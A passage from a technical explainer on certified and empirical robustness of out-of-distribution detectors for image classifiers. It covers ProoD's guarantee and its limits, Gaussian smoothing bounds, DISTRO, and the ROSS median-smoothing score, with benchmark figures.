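The last hidden layer ends in ReLUs, so its outputs are never negative. Far enough along a ray from the origin, each output either stays constant or grows linearly with distance, because one that kept falling would eventually drop below zero. If at least one grows, its negative weight drives g towards minus infinity. Then p(in|x) approaches 0, and every class's probability approaches 1/K.

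The small network above has negative output weights too. Doubling its input to (1.0, 0.8) gives g = −6.6, and multiplying the original input by 10 gives g = −38.6. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence falls from 0.162 at the original input to 0.101 at the doubled input and almost exactly 0.100 at ten times the original.

The guarantee fails along any ray where no hidden unit grows. In the small network, both units stay off however far the input (−1, −1) is scaled up, so g stays at 1.4 and the limit on confidence stays at 0.82. Meinke and colleagues looked for such directions in a real discriminator by using gradients to raise g far from the origin. In all 100 directions they found, p(in|x) still fell to zero. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the exception rarely matters.

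### Limits of the guarantee

A certificate covers changes to one particular image. It doesn't show that the next unfamiliar image will have a low confidence limit, and the guaranteed AUROC on a test set only estimates how often that will happen. Like outlier exposure, ProoD needs suitable outliers for training.

The budget of 0.01 is also small, although the limits still work fairly well at a larger one. Raising the budget to 8/255 (about 0.031) without retraining lowered guaranteed AUROC from 0.461 to 0.392 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 0.575 to 0.428 for Restricted ImageNet against flowers. But an attacker who can add a visible sticker or pattern isn't bound by either budget.

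The most serious limitation for practical use is that ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% on all these test sets, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Attacks raised the FPR95 to at least 98.7%, so a tighter calculation would barely help. The discriminator alone did better: its guaranteed FPR95 was 64% to 68% for the three sets of photographs tested against Restricted ImageNet. However, it accepted 59% of the flowers even without an attack, compared with 18.5% for ProoD.

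Proved robustness can also be far below measured robustness. Meinke and colleagues attached their discriminator to a classifier that was trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and had an accuracy of 87.4%. Against CIFAR-100, the combined model's AUROC under attack was 0.756, but its guaranteed AUROC was 0.143. Almost all of the measured robustness came from the classifier, which scored 0.753 alone. The classifier may be much more robust than ProoD, but only a stronger attack or a better proof could show whether it is.

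### Smoothing

Smoothing offers a different kind of proof that works with any network. The detector makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and averages their scores. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the average score cannot change much.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, restate the standard limit. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1, their average is G, and the noise has standard deviation σ. A change with an ℓ2 length of r can raise the average to at most

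Φ(Φ⁻¹(G) + r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. If G is 0.30, a change half as long as σ can raise it to 0.49, one as long as σ to 0.68, and one twice as long to 0.93.

These limits suit changes with a small ℓ2 length. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, as ProoD's budget allows, gives an ℓ2 length of 0.55. Covering a change of that size would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.55, which would hide most of the picture.

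In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to existing detectors, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image with σ = 0.12. Because they estimated the averages from samples, each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They reported high ℓ2 "guaranteed" AUROCs, including 0.972 for ATOM on CIFAR-10, but these figures are not lower limits in the sense used above. Their theorem applies only when the smoothed confidence is above one half, and they gave every other image a score of 0. That is the best possible score for an OOD image, even though their theorem does not rule out a much higher one after an attack. The certified distance also varies by image. At a smoothed confidence of 0.6, it is only 0.03, or about a seventh of one 8-bit step if spread over the whole image.

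Franco and colleagues' own detector, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's certified discriminator and puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove noise, including any added by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC under attack rose from 0.642 for ProoD to 0.832. This improvement was measured, not proven, and the guaranteed AUROC for a budget of 0.01, which still comes from ProoD's discriminator, stayed at about 0.595. They acknowledge that random noise in the diffusion step makes standard attacks less effective, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker test. The improvement was also smaller, from 0.646 to 0.717, when they retrained the methods on the same type of network.

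### ROSS: smoothing without a certificate

When scores have no fixed range, as with energy, one extreme value can dominate their average, so Chiang and colleagues use the median. They prove that after any change to the input shorter than r, the median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy scores, Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ). For r = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 69th percentile is below the detector's threshold, no change shorter than σ/2 can get the input accepted. They developed the method to certify the boxes that object detectors draw around objects.

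ROSS, the May 2026 framework of Stoica and colleagues, also uses a median. Its full score is

min(S₉₅, M) + max(0, M − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/s),

where M is the median of the 25 noisy scores, S₉₅ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, s measures how much the scores vary, and λ is 0.05. The bonus for stable scores therefore applies only above S₉₅. The noisy copies can go through the network together, so scoring an image took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

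In tests with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, attacks on OOD images with a budget of 8/255 reduced the AUROC of the fDBD score to 0.110, and ROSS raised it to 0.447. Stoica and colleagues describe this as empirical resistance and do not calculate a certificate to guarantee it.

A certificate for ROSS would be possible in principle, but it would cover only tiny changes to the input. The bonus never moves an input across S₉₅, so at that threshold a proof about the median would also cover the full score. ROSS uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If both use the same pixel scale, the change is 17 times the standard deviation, and the upper percentile is indistinguishable from 100%. With only 25 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the largest change that the median proof could cover has an ℓ2 length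 of about 0.07, equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of one 8-bit step.
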